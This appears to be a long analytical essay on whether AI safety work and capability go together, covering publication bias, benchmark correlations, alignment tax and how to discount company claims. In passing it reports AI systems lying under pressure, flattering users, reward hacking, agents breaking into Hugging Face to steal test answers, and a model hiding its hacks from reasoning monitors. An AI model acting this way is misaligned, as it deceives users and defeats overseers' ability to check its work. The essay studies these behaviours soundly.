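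OpenAI rejected this account in a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It wrote that all three had violated clear policies on sensitive information, and that its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what they described in their open letter. It said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors. It responded to the researchers' warnings about monitoring by pointing to work it had already published on the subject.

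Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI hasn't described the breach. Zvi Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that most people outside the company who discussed the case believed the researchers, while people inside it didn't comment. This is weak evidence of who is right, since the public heard detailed accounts from the researchers but only a general statement from OpenAI.

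The dismissals could reduce what outsiders learn even if OpenAI had good reasons for them. Employees who don't know what the three did wrong may decide it is safest to tell evaluators less. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the researchers raised this worry in their letter. If employees were less candid, evidence against convergence would probably be hidden, such as cases of very capable agents doing things nobody wanted. But OpenAI hasn't hidden all such evidence. METR published a detailed report on the Hugging Face incident in late August, and OpenAI has begun to share more information about cases in which its models behave badly. It also cancelled a model launch, citing safety concerns, the same week the dismissals became public.

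### Why good news also goes unpublished

Companies have a reason to hide some of the best evidence that safety and capability go together, as well as results that make the two look incompatible. If a safety technique makes a model more useful, a company that publishes it helps its competitors.

Sam Marks described this problem in the discussion of *What just happened?*, while defending alignment research at AI companies. He wrote that he had recently been publishing less of his work, for three reasons. Much of the work is "boring" because his team applies an obvious technique and deals with difficulties specific to Anthropic's training system. Publishing some of it would reveal proprietary information about that system. And some of it "also makes models more commercially valuable", so he would have to argue for publication with colleagues who care more about winning the commercial race or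 who worry about speeding up competitors.

Marks's testimony is useful because he leads a safety team and knows what it hasn't published. But Anthropic benefits if people believe its unpublished safety work is valuable, and nobody outside the company can check. Marks didn't say how much of the work falls under each reason. He did admit that publishing less was "maybe a bad sign" about whether he was working on the right things, which someone advertising the research wouldn't say.

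Ngo thought the trouble with publishing was closely related to what was wrong with Marks's approach. Marks had compared some safety researchers to engineers who make weapons more accurate to spare civilians, knowing this also makes their army more effective. Ngo replied that those engineers would have difficulty publishing too. Both men assumed the work helps safety and capability at once, but they disagreed about whether that makes it worth doing.

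Delaney and colleagues anticipated this kind of secrecy in 2024 and identified another kind, unrelated to profit. A company may withhold research on making models resistant to attack because attackers could learn from it. Such a paper might have shown that a safeguard reduced a model's capabilities very little or a great deal, so withholding it could bias the evidence in either direction.

Safety researchers also censor themselves. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute decided to keep its research private by default because it feared the work would help people build more capable AI. Any safety research it withheld for this reason would have been evidence of convergence. According to Ngo, a researcher known as Janus understood chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, more than a year before the technique became widely known. Ngo's understanding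 is that Janus didn't publicise it widely because it might speed up AI, which Janus apparently thought would make the world less safe. But Marks now considers it fortunate that models produce readable text that roughly narrates their thoughts, because people can monitor it. Researchers who withhold an idea may therefore be wrong about whether it is evidence of convergence or conflict.

### How the filters combine

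Secrecy distorts the evidence only if companies hide one kind of result more than the other. Let "convergent" findings be those in which safety work helped a product, and "divergent" findings those in which it made the product worse. The ratio of convergent to divergent findings in print is then

published ratio = true ratio × (share of convergent findings published ÷ share of divergent findings published)

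Suppose a company has 50 findings that support convergence and 50 that support divergence. If it publishes 30% of the first group and 10% of the second, 15 of the 20 published findings will support convergence. If it reverses those percentages, only five of the 20 will. If it publishes 20% of each, readers will see the correct balance even though 80% of the findings remain unpublished.

The table also includes the adoption filter, since it affects funding and publication too.

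| Filter | What it removes | Which way it tilts the record |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption by companies | Safety methods that make products worse | Towards convergence |
| Company funding | Work by researchers whose topics or methods don't suit the company | Probably towards convergence |
| Donors who avoid duplicating company research | Safety work that companies would pay for themselves | Towards conflict |
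| Protection of the company's reputation | Findings that a product is unsafe or that a safeguard works badly | Usually towards convergence |
| Trade secrecy | Safety work that makes models more valuable | Towards conflict |
| Security | Details that would help attackers | Unclear |
| Researchers' fear of speeding up AI | Safety work with uses in products, and dangerous ideas for improving capability | Either way |
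| Lack of interest | Routine work and studies that found no effect | Unclear |

Nobody outside the companies knows how strong each filter is, so outsiders can't add up the rows. But some filters probably weaken with time. A valuable technique becomes less secret as competitors rediscover it, employees change jobs and embargoes end. The company may also put it into a product, where outsiders can see the benefit even if they don't know the cause. A study showing that a safeguard made a product worse has no such route to the public, and the company may never have a reason to release it. Over several years, the published record is therefore likely to lean towards convergence, even if companies are hiding many convergent results at any one time.

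Companies could reveal how strong the filters are without giving away secrets. Bak-Coleman and colleagues suggest that journals require industry research on human subjects to have approval from an independent ethics board, and perhaps to be listed in a public register. This would help show how much attempted research is never published. An AI company could do something similar for safety by reporting each year how many studies it finished, how many it withheld and why. Marks favours a stronger measure that would require companies to devote a substantial part of their computing power to safety research that they make public.

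As another option, a commenter in the same discussion proposed that researchers who are afraid of speeding up AI could publish a hash of each idea, which is a short code computed from the text. Nobody can recover the idea from the code, but once the idea is public anyway, the researcher can release the original text and prove that it existed earlier. Someone who had considered doing this replied that showing an early idea was any good takes a lot of writing, and perhaps experiments. The method would also work only for people who wanted credit for their restraint, and a company with an embarrassing result would have no reason to use it.

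## Finding measurements that do not rest on the speaker's word

Once a company releases a model, outsiders can test it even if they don't know which safety methods the company dropped or which results it kept secret. Some researchers compare many models to see whether the more capable ones are also safer. Others measure a single model before and after safety training, which comes closer to showing what the training did.

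### Comparing models' safety with their capability

In 2024 Richard Ren and colleagues at the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and several universities made the comparison reported in *Safetywashing*. The models they tested are long out of date, but their method works equally well on new ones.

The researchers began with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 standard capability tests, including MMLU, a large set of exam questions, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They rescaled the models' scores on each test to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that tests with widely spread scores would not count for more than the others.

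Next they combined the 12 results into one capability score for each model:

capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Here each z is the model's rescaled result on one test, and each w is that test's weight. Principal component analysis chooses the weights to spread the models' scores as widely as possible, with the constraint that the squares of the weights add up to 1. One score can stand in for 12 test results only if models that do well on one test tend to do well on the rest. They did, and the single score captured about 71% of the variation among the chat models.

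Finally, the researchers ran the same models on each safety benchmark, scored so that higher always meant safer, and calculated the Spearman correlation between safety and capability. This correlation is 100% if both scores rank the models in the same order, −100% if one ranking reverses the other, and around 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
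|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving the kind of answers people prefer in conversation | 78.7% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating whatever answer the user favours | −66.8% |

For comparison, the capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, and American students' math scores on two college entrance exams, the SAT and the ACT, correlate at 81.5%. ETHICS, TruthfulQA and MT-Bench therefore correlated with capability about as strongly as another capability test would.

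The more capable models were also more sycophantic. The correlation was almost the same, at −65.6%, in base models, which developers haven't yet trained to act as assistants. So training on human ratings can't be the only cause.

A correlation measures how consistently two things move together, not how much either changes. MACHIAVELLI scores differed little between models, so the decline with capability may be small. With only 26 models, a true correlation anywhere between about −10% and −75% could plausibly have produced the MACHIAVELLI figure.

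### Two readings of a high correlation

A high correlation between safety benchmark scores and capability might mean that models become safer as they become more capable, or that the benchmark is mostly measuring capability. TruthfulQA may have the second problem because a model that knows more facts will repeat fewer misconceptions, even if it is just as willing to deceive. A knowledgeable but dishonest model would also do well on ETHICS, which tests whether a model can recognise wrongdoing, not whether it refrains from it.

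*Safetywashing* takes a high correlation with capability as a sign that a benchmark probably measures capability. But the correlation can't establish this by itself. If capability made models safer, a perfect safety test would also correlate highly with capability, and *Safetywashing* acknowledges that more capable systems are less likely to cause accidents. To choose between these explanations, someone has to look at what earns points on the test and whether a model could earn them without behaving any better.

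Under either reading, a company cannot cite such a score as proof that its safety work succeeded, since a bigger model would probably have raised the score anyway. But the readings have different consequences for policy. If the safety improvement is real, that problem may need little extra work, whereas if the test only measures capability, nobody yet knows how safe the models are.

Developers have made this mistake with benchmarks whose creators warned against it. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes questions whose context makes the right answer clear. These mostly test reading comprehension and serve as a comparison for the ambiguous questions, which reveal bias. Scores on the unambiguous questions have a 76.8% correlation with capability, yet Google DeepMind reported them as a safety measure.

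Researchers sometimes disagree about whether a test measures safety or capability. *Safetywashing* treats Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers, as a measure of alignment with human preferences. *PropensityBench* (2025) uses the same leaderboard as its measure of general capability. Anyone who used it for both would find perfect convergence, because they would be comparing the same scores.

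### Separating honesty from knowledge

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, tried to measure honesty in a way that knowledge alone couldn't improve. They gave a model a task that pressured it to state something false, then asked it about the same fact neutrally, for example what the American poverty rate was in 2020. They repeated the neutral question and treated a stable answer as the model's belief. If the model's statement under pressure contradicted that belief, they counted it as a lie. If the model repeated a mistaken belief, they counted it as inaccurate but honest.

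Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 87.3%) but less honest (−59.9%). Companies' choices also seemed to matter a great deal, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied on 26.6% of the examples and xAI's Grok 2 on 63%.

The negative correlation may be partly an effect of the scoring. MASK doesn't count a lie when a model has no stable belief to contradict, so a weak model has fewer opportunities to lie. Suppose two models each lie on half the questions they have beliefs about. If the stronger one has beliefs about 90% of the questions and the weaker one about 50%, their scored lying rates will be 45% and 25%, although they are equally dishonest. The result is therefore better evidence that accuracy and honesty differ than that capability makes models dishonest.

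Such a trend can also reverse. Ren and colleagues point out that bigger models at first did worse on TruthfulQA because they repeated popular misconceptions more often, but that still bigger models later reversed this pattern. The MASK results date from early 2025.

### What the newer comparisons add

Later studies have found different relationships between safety and capability. *PropensityBench*, which tests how inclined AI agents are to use dangerous abilities, found a correlation of only about 10% between safety and general capability. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) scored Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, at 0.89 and Mistral Large at 0.17.

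The disagreement may arise because "safety" covers several unrelated things. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examined 56 benchmarks and found that those labelled with the same capability usually ranked models similarly. Benchmarks labelled with the same safety concept, such as refusal or bias, often didn't, and correlations between their rankings were frequently near zero or negative. The paper doesn't conclude that the safety benchmarks are badly made, because a concept like bias may have several independent parts. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) compared nine benchmarks from the *Safetywashing* data whose scores capability doesn't explain. Three tests of jailbreak resistance agreed closely, but many other pairs were almost unrelated. Someone who claims that capable models are safer should therefore say which kind of safety they mean,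 because a company could find a benchmark to support almost any answer.

The same safety benchmark can correlate strongly or weakly with capability depending on the scoring formula. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) studied R-Judge, a benchmark in which models judge whether an agent has behaved safely. F1, a common formula, rewards catching dangerous behaviour but gives no credit for recognising safe behaviour as safe. F1 scores had a correlation of 72% to 82% with MMLU. A program that called everything dangerous would have an F1 score of 0.69, higher than five of the 21 real models. When the researchers scored only how often models recognised safe behaviour, the correlation fell to between 4% and 32%.

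The same paper shows how results from a few models can mislead. Among the first seven models, those better at recognising safe behaviour on R-Judge tended to do worse on AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful requests. The correlation was −64% for those seven models but 2% for 18. A critic who had stopped at seven could have reported a trade-off between two kinds of safety that probably doesn't exist.

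The most encouraging recent comparison comes from Gray Swan, an AI safety and security startup. Its benchmark measures reward hacking, getting a reward by a shortcut instead of doing the task, and some of the most capable models available did this least. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of tests, the lowest rate of any model, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1%. Several other developers' models had rates above 10%.

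But capability may not be the reason. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 to steal test answers, developers had a strong incentive to train this behaviour away. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes a study of training aimed only at capability, by researchers from IBM and the University of Notre Dame. It reports that such training could lead models to exploit shortcuts, even while they genuinely improved, and that this became more common as capability rose and carried over to new tasks. The two results are compatible if capability training encourages cheating and the leading companies have learned to correct it, which would be a success for safety work rather than evidence that capable models are safe by default.

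### Why comparing models doesn't test a safety method

Suppose three models score 40, 60 and 80 on capability, and 30, 50 and 70 on safety. A new safety method raises each model's safety score by 10 points but lowers its capability score by 3. The models now score 37, 57 and 77 on capability, and 40, 60 and 80 on safety. The correlation between capability and safety is 100% both before and after, even though the method made every model less capable. Comparing the models with each other can't detect this loss, because the differences between them have other causes.

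*Safetywashing* gives a real example involving calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches its chance of being right. The Brier score, in its simplest form, takes the gap between a model's confidence and the outcome (1 if it was right, 0 if it was wrong), squares it and averages the results. Lower is better. A model that is right 60% of the time but always claims 90% confidence scores

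0.6 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.9)² = 0.33

If its developers train it to claim 60% instead, its score improves to 0.24 with no change in accuracy. The Brier score can therefore detect a real gain in calibration within a single model. But a stronger model that is right 90% of the time and claims 99% confidence scores about 0.10, so it scores better than the well-calibrated weaker model despite being overconfident. Across the language models in the paper, the correlation between Brier scores and accuracy was 95.5%. For another calibration measure, based only on the mismatch between confidence and accuracy, the correlation with accuracy was 20.1%.

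The same limit applies to critics of convergence. The negative correlation for sycophancy doesn't show that making a model less sycophantic would make it less capable. To find that out, someone would have to change one model's sycophancy and measure its capability again.

### Measuring a model before and after safety training

OpenAI made an early before-and-after comparison when it used human feedback to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. People preferred InstructGPT's answers, but it did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests of question answering and translation. Mixing in some of GPT-3's original training text during the new training removed most of the loss.

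A loss of a few points on a test can be easier to compare with other downsides of a safety measure if it is expressed as extra computing. If the safer model has to produce two answers and keep the better one to match its old performance, the alignment tax is 100%. If it needs four answers on a tenth of its tasks and one on the rest, the tax is 30%. These figures are in the same units as the 23.7% of extra computing that Anthropic's early classifiers needed.

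Recent measurements mostly concern reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. *Safety Tax* (2025) measured such models after each of two stages of training. Teaching them to reason made them less safe. Further training on safety examples restored much of the lost safety but lowered their accuracy on three reasoning benchmarks. One set of safety examples contained simple refusals of harmful requests, and the other, SafeChain, included reasoning. Training on simple refusals made the models safer than training on SafeChain did, but lowered their accuracy more.

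This is good evidence that some safety training makes some models worse at reasoning. It is weaker evidence about how much reasoning ability companies' models lose in practice, because a company can mix safety examples into reasoning training instead of adding them at the end. *Safety Tax* limits its finding to training in sequence. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists several attempts to reduce the loss, such as freezing the parts of the model that matter most for reasoning. It also cites work that found a better balance between safety and reasoning when the safety examples used shorter chains of reasoning. The alignment tax seems to depend heavily on the method, so a single figure for it would mean little.

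Researchers also define the tax in ways that affect what they can find. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines it as the phenomenon that safety training "will inevitably sacrifice model general performance". This makes a cost part of the definition, when whether there is a cost ought to be an open question. *SAVeR²* (2026) starts more neutrally, with the change in reasoning performance:

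change = reasoning score after safety training − reasoning score before

A measure that counts any fall in score as a tax and any gain as no tax is reasonable for a single model but misleading when averaged. If three methods change the score by −6, 0 and +6 points, the average change is zero, but the average tax is 2 points. To judge whether safety helps or hurts, a reader needs the changes themselves, including the gains.

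*SAVeR²* attributes the whole change to safety training, which isn't fully justified because a model can lose some of its skills after further training on almost anything. A better comparison would be with a second copy of the model given the same amount of training on ordinary text. If the safety-trained copy loses 6 points and the other loses 4, only 2 points come from the safety content.

Safety measurements need the same care. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) notes that researchers generally measure safety by whether a model refuses harmful questions. A model that refuses everything, or has become too confused to answer anything, could therefore look very safe.

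These researchers have stakes of their own. *SAVeR²* proposes a method meant to make reasoning models safer without weakening them, which looks most valuable if the original tax was large and the remaining one is small. Several groups that report the tax are in the same position. The survey interpreted earlier work as showing that remedies had reduced the loss to a slight one.

### When the visible measure improves and alignment doesn't

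In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT‑4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed its tests. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other changes. Each change looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had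 no sycophancy test in its release process, and it released the update based on the users' approval, despite the testers' doubts.

For a short time, the measures OpenAI used to predict product value improved while the model became less aligned by OpenAI's own standards. But the company quickly reversed the update, partly because of what it saw in early use, so supporters of convergence can fairly say that the flattery was bad for the product too. Their argument would be weaker for subtler flattery that users kept enjoying and nobody at the company noticed.

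Google found a similar gap inside a training run. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small, non-product run in which training put pressure on the model's written reasoning as well as its answers. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the main results. Words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, so anyone who judged the run by that reasoning would have seen a great improvement. But signs of hacking in the model's solutions became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

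If the features are a good guide to the number of hacks, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled:

1.26 × 36.4 ÷ 11.2 ≈ 4.1

Google also examined a comparable run in which the training process couldn't see the reasoning. The model kept mentioning hacks at about the same rate, which suggests that the pressure on its reasoning caused the silence in the other run. This comparison makes the result much stronger than a before-and-after measurement. The result is weaker evidence about capability, because Google studied what the model revealed, not how useful it was. It does show that a company could sincerely report falling rates of misbehaviour while the misbehaviour grew.

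### Ranking evidence by who controlled it

The table orders evidence by how much control the company has over it, from experiments outsiders run on their own downloaded copy of a model (least) to an executive's description of results that nobody else can see (most).

| Evidence | What the company controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders retrain a downloaded model and measure the change | Which models it makes available to download | *Safety Tax* |
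| Outsiders test a released model with unpublished questions | How it trained the model and which version it provides | The 500 examples that MASK keeps private |
| Outsiders test a released model with public questions | The same, and it can train the model for the test | TruthfulQA |
| Outsiders study internal systems by invitation | Who comes in, what they see and for how long | METR's six days at OpenAI |
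| The company publishes an unwelcome result | Whether to publish and how to explain it | OpenAI on GPT‑4o, Google on silent hacks |
| The company publishes a welcome result | The same, and which tests and comparisons to include | Google's comparisons of Argon with older models |
| Someone at the company describes unpublished results | Nearly everything | Sam Marks on safety work that Anthropic keeps private |

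A company's unwelcome results are more credible than its welcome ones because it has less reason to invent or exaggerate them. They are more credible still if the company could have hidden them. Millions of people had already seen GPT‑4o's flattery, so OpenAI revealed little by admitting it. Its disclosure that it overruled testers is more credible because it could have kept that quiet. Google could have kept its whole experiment private, but the result also supports its existing policy, which Zvi Mowshowitz describes in *Gemini 4 Argon* as avoiding training directly against the systems that monitor a model's reasoning.

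Mowshowitz also shows that a company can make its results look better by choosing what to compare them with. He found that Google compared Argon sometimes with Gemini 3.8 Flash and sometimes with Gemini 3.1 Pro, so that Argon always came out ahead, most clearly on sycophancy. This selection could be misleading even if each comparison was accurate.

The table ranks companies' control because companies make most of the claims about convergence, but critics also choose tests. The Center for AI Safety helped write *Safetywashing*, which criticized existing benchmarks, and then helped build MASK as a better one. Outsiders can check the Center's choices more easily than a company's because it has published MASK's code and most of its questions.

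An outsider's experiment on a small downloaded model may be free of commercial influence but still be a poor guide to a much larger model. Tests of the largest models have a different problem, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Mowshowitz reports that Argon recognises tests much more often than earlier Gemini models did, and that the evidence is mixed on how much this affects its results.

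Outsiders can also apply new tests to old models. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, an ability that could help a model hide its intentions from a monitor. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark that revealed it didn't exist yet. Google therefore couldn't have trained the model to do well on that benchmark or left out an embarrassing score. Such tests are possible only while outsiders can still use the old model, so a company that retires a model without releasing its weights prevents them from running any test invented later.

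## Working out how far to discount the claim

Often nobody has run the experiment a reader would want, and the only evidence that safety and capability go together is somebody's word. That word is weaker evidence when the speaker has a stake in the claim. How much weaker depends on how likely the speaker would be to say the same thing if it were false.

### From a statement to a probability

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given evidence, is simplest to apply with odds. The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false.

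posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are a listener's odds that the claim is true before hearing the statement, and the posterior odds are what those odds should be afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the statement is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Daniela Amodei told Stanford students that it is "really good for business to be safe". A precise version of the claim might be that business customers reward a safer model enough to repay what the safety cost. If a listener initially gives this a 30% chance, the prior odds are 0.3 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.43. As president of a company known for safety, Amodei would almost certainly say it if it were true, perhaps with 95% probability. She would probably also say it if it were false, perhaps with 80% probability, because she may sincerely believe it and her company gains from her saying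 it. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often executives say such things.

0.43 × (0.95 ÷ 0.80) ≈ 0.51

Odds of 0.51 are a probability of 0.51 ÷ 1.51, or about 34%. The listener started at 30%, so the remark should barely change their mind. The table compares the remark with two other statements, using the same starting point.

| Statement | Chance of hearing it if the claim is true | Chance of hearing it if the claim is false | Likelihood ratio | Listener's new belief |
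|---|---|---|---|---|
| An interested party says that safety pays | 95% | 80% | 1.19 | 34% |
| A disinterested expert says that safety pays | 60% | 10% | 6 | 72% |
| An interested party says that safety doesn't pay | 5% | 20% | 0.25 | 10% |

Even when the claim is true, the disinterested expert is less likely than the executive to make it, perhaps because the expert has no settled opinion. The expert's statement is still stronger evidence, because the expert seldom makes the claim when it is false. The last row assumes that the executive has to either affirm or deny the claim. Because she has a stake in the answer, her affirming it is nearly worthless as evidence, but her denying it would be valuable evidence against it.

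Motivated reasoning explains only part of the gap between 72% and 34%. In the experiments with lawyers and auditors, having a stake in a doubtful claim seemed to multiply a person's odds of accepting it by about 1.5 to 2. Doubling the expert's odds would raise the 60% to 75% and the 10% to about 18%. The likelihood ratio would then be about 4.1, and the listener would still end up at 64%. The rest of the discount is for selective speech. Executives prepare what they say in public, and they rarely volunteer that their company's strategy is failing. An engineer's answer to an anonymous survey therefore deserves a much smaller discount than an executive's speech, even if the two own the same number of shares.

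### Why three colleagues don't count as three witnesses

If three disinterested experts reached the same view independently, their likelihood ratios would multiply to 6 × 6 × 6 = 216, and the listener's belief would rise from 30% to 99%. If the second and third had taken the view from the first expert's memo, the listener's belief would stay at 72%, the level it reached after hearing the first expert.

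Even a moderate chance of copying makes the second expert's opinion much weaker evidence. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the second expert repeats the first. The second would then agree 80% of the time if the claim were true and 55% of the time if it were false, so the likelihood ratio for the second opinion would be about 1.45 instead of 6. After hearing both experts, the listener would be 79% confident in the claim, compared with 94% if the experts were independent.

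Colleagues at an AI company read the same internal results, hear the same arguments and own the same shares, so their opinions are not independent. If three of them endorse convergence, the listener's belief should stay close to 34%. Even if their opinions were fully independent, it would rise only to 42%.

A company can also increase the number of people who vouch for a claim without anyone lying. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Dario Amodei as saying that when new recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to give this reason to the companies they turned down, and that those companies usually become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz worries that candidates may mention the practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic. A rival that hears the same reason from ten candidates should take into account that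 Amodei asked all ten to give it.

Competitors are more independent than colleagues, because each could gain by contradicting the others. But *AI leaders beg* (2026), Ya Libnan's repost of an Axios article, reports that leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind spoke in favour of limits on AI within hours of each other on 30 November 2026. They faced the same public alarm and prospect of regulation, so their agreement is stronger evidence than one company's statement but much weaker than three independent ones.

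### What a listener can check, and what silence reveals

The discount applies to taking someone's word, so it shrinks as listeners become able to check the evidence themselves. The Stanford Daily quotes Daniela Amodei's reason for thinking safety is good for business: "Most businesses are not looking to have models that are unsafe." Anyone could check this by asking businesses. It would probably hold up, but it supports a weaker conclusion than hers, because a customer can dislike unsafe models and still buy the most capable one.

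Accurate evidence can still mislead if an interested party chose it. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) includes an example in which a furnace salesman shows a customer a chart on which one model has a low lifetime cost. The chart may be accurate, but the customer should ask what the salesman left out.

Economists including Paul Milgrom have worked out what a rational buyer should infer when a seller withholds information. Suppose AI companies have safety scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each can publish its score or withhold it but can't falsify it. If buyers assumed that silent companies averaged 50, every company above 50 would publish. The silent companies would then average 25, so those above 25 would publish too, and so on until only the company with the lowest score had no reason to publish. Buyers should therefore assume that a company that withholds its score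 has the lowest one possible.

This conclusion is too harsh if some companies never ran the test. Suppose half of them didn't run it, but their scores would have had the same spread as the others'. Buyers then can't tell a silent company with a bad score from an untested one. A tested company will stay silent if its score is below the average for all silent companies, which is about 41. A buyer should think only a little worse of a silent company than of an average one.

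Silence is most revealing when a company certainly has the answer and could easily publish it. If it has reported the same jailbreak test for every previous model but omits it for the newest, buyers have good reason to suspect a bad result. Silence about unreleased research reveals much less, because companies keep good findings secret as well as bad ones. A direct question can make silence more informative. If an interviewer asks which safety measure has lost the company the most customers, the company can no longer excuse its silence by saying that nobody wanted to know.

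### Anthropic's delay as a statement against interest

A statement against interest is one that would hurt the speaker if people believed it. An action that requires a sacrifice can be stronger evidence, because the speaker makes the sacrifice whether or not it persuades anyone.

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower development of the most powerful AI. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that he proposed laws requiring risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside AI companies and limits on using AI to build better AI. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. The delay was mainly to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights,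 the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft, so in this case safety work did slow capability.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes regulation to serve itself. He argued, as quoted in Ya Libnan, that the rules would impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but makers of small custom models can't. Anthropic had revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. If complying with a rule cost $33 million, it would take about a thousandth of that revenue, but all the revenue of a start-up with sales of $33 million.

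Sacks's charge is plausible, though not for the companies he had in mind. As Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* explains, Amodei's law would cover only companies at or near the frontier, so most small custom models would be exempt. But a company trying to catch up with Anthropic would face the same overhead with far less money. Amodei's call for laws therefore earns little credit as a statement against interest, though the laws might still be good.

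Sacks's charge doesn't apply to the training delay, which puts no burden on anyone else. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks had told the two companies in September to slow down and stop asking for anything in return. The delay comes fairly close to what he asked for.

It is harder to establish how much Anthropic gave up by delaying. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see training begin, and that the company released Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 that autumn as usual. Model weights are also some of Anthropic's most valuable property, so a company that cared only about profit might have paused to protect them too. In a comment on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei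 Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, RogerDearnaley pointed to other sacrifices, including moving a significant number of researchers from capability to safety. That would be better evidence if Anthropic published how many it moved.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives a median forecast that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, since other research continues, though the group thinks this is slightly too low. The forecast is a good reason to doubt that the delay made anyone much safer. It doesn't show that the delay did little harm to Anthropic's business, because Anthropic could lose weeks of its commercial lead even if dangerous AI arrived almost on schedule.

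Lifland's group wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, so it has a motive to find voluntary measures inadequate. But it gave more credit to another of Anthropic's promises, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in capabilities research. If Anthropic keeps doing this as AI takes over more of the research, the group expects full automation of AI research to be delayed by about two weeks. The group would be unlikely to point this out if it were determined to belittle Anthropic.

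Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. This doesn't reliably show that the market rewards safety, as a supporter of convergence might argue, or that Anthropic sacrificed nothing, as a sceptic might. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026) lists other likely causes, including rumours of high revenue and the share's addition to widely followed stock indexes. Investors also already knew about the delay, which EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) had reported 11 days earlier from the company's prospectus, the document that describes a business to potential shareholders.

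The prospectus allows a better test, because investors and the public like to hear different things. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety when addressing investors. Amodei wrote in his public essay that the company had repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead. Each description suited its audience, so both need a large discount. The delay appears in both documents, and Tech Trenches, despite its scepticism, accepts that there was some real delay, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

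Anthropic also warned investors that safety measures might slow its progress and reduce its revenue. It would probably have included this warning whether or not its safety work was expensive, because a company protects itself by listing everything that could go wrong. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* cites Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, who noted that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks.

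A company's private lobbying can reveal more than its public proposals. In October Politico reported on a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. According to Tech Trenches, the bill would have let the government halt a model only by asking a federal judge, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The draft suggests that Anthropic would have settled for weaker rules than Amodei later proposed. It also weakens the charge of regulatory capture somewhat, since rules that seldom apply would do little to hinder competitors.

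Anthropic probably gave up some speed for security and alignment. This counts against the claim that safety work never slows capability, but it leaves open whether customers eventually reward safety.

### When speakers declare their interests

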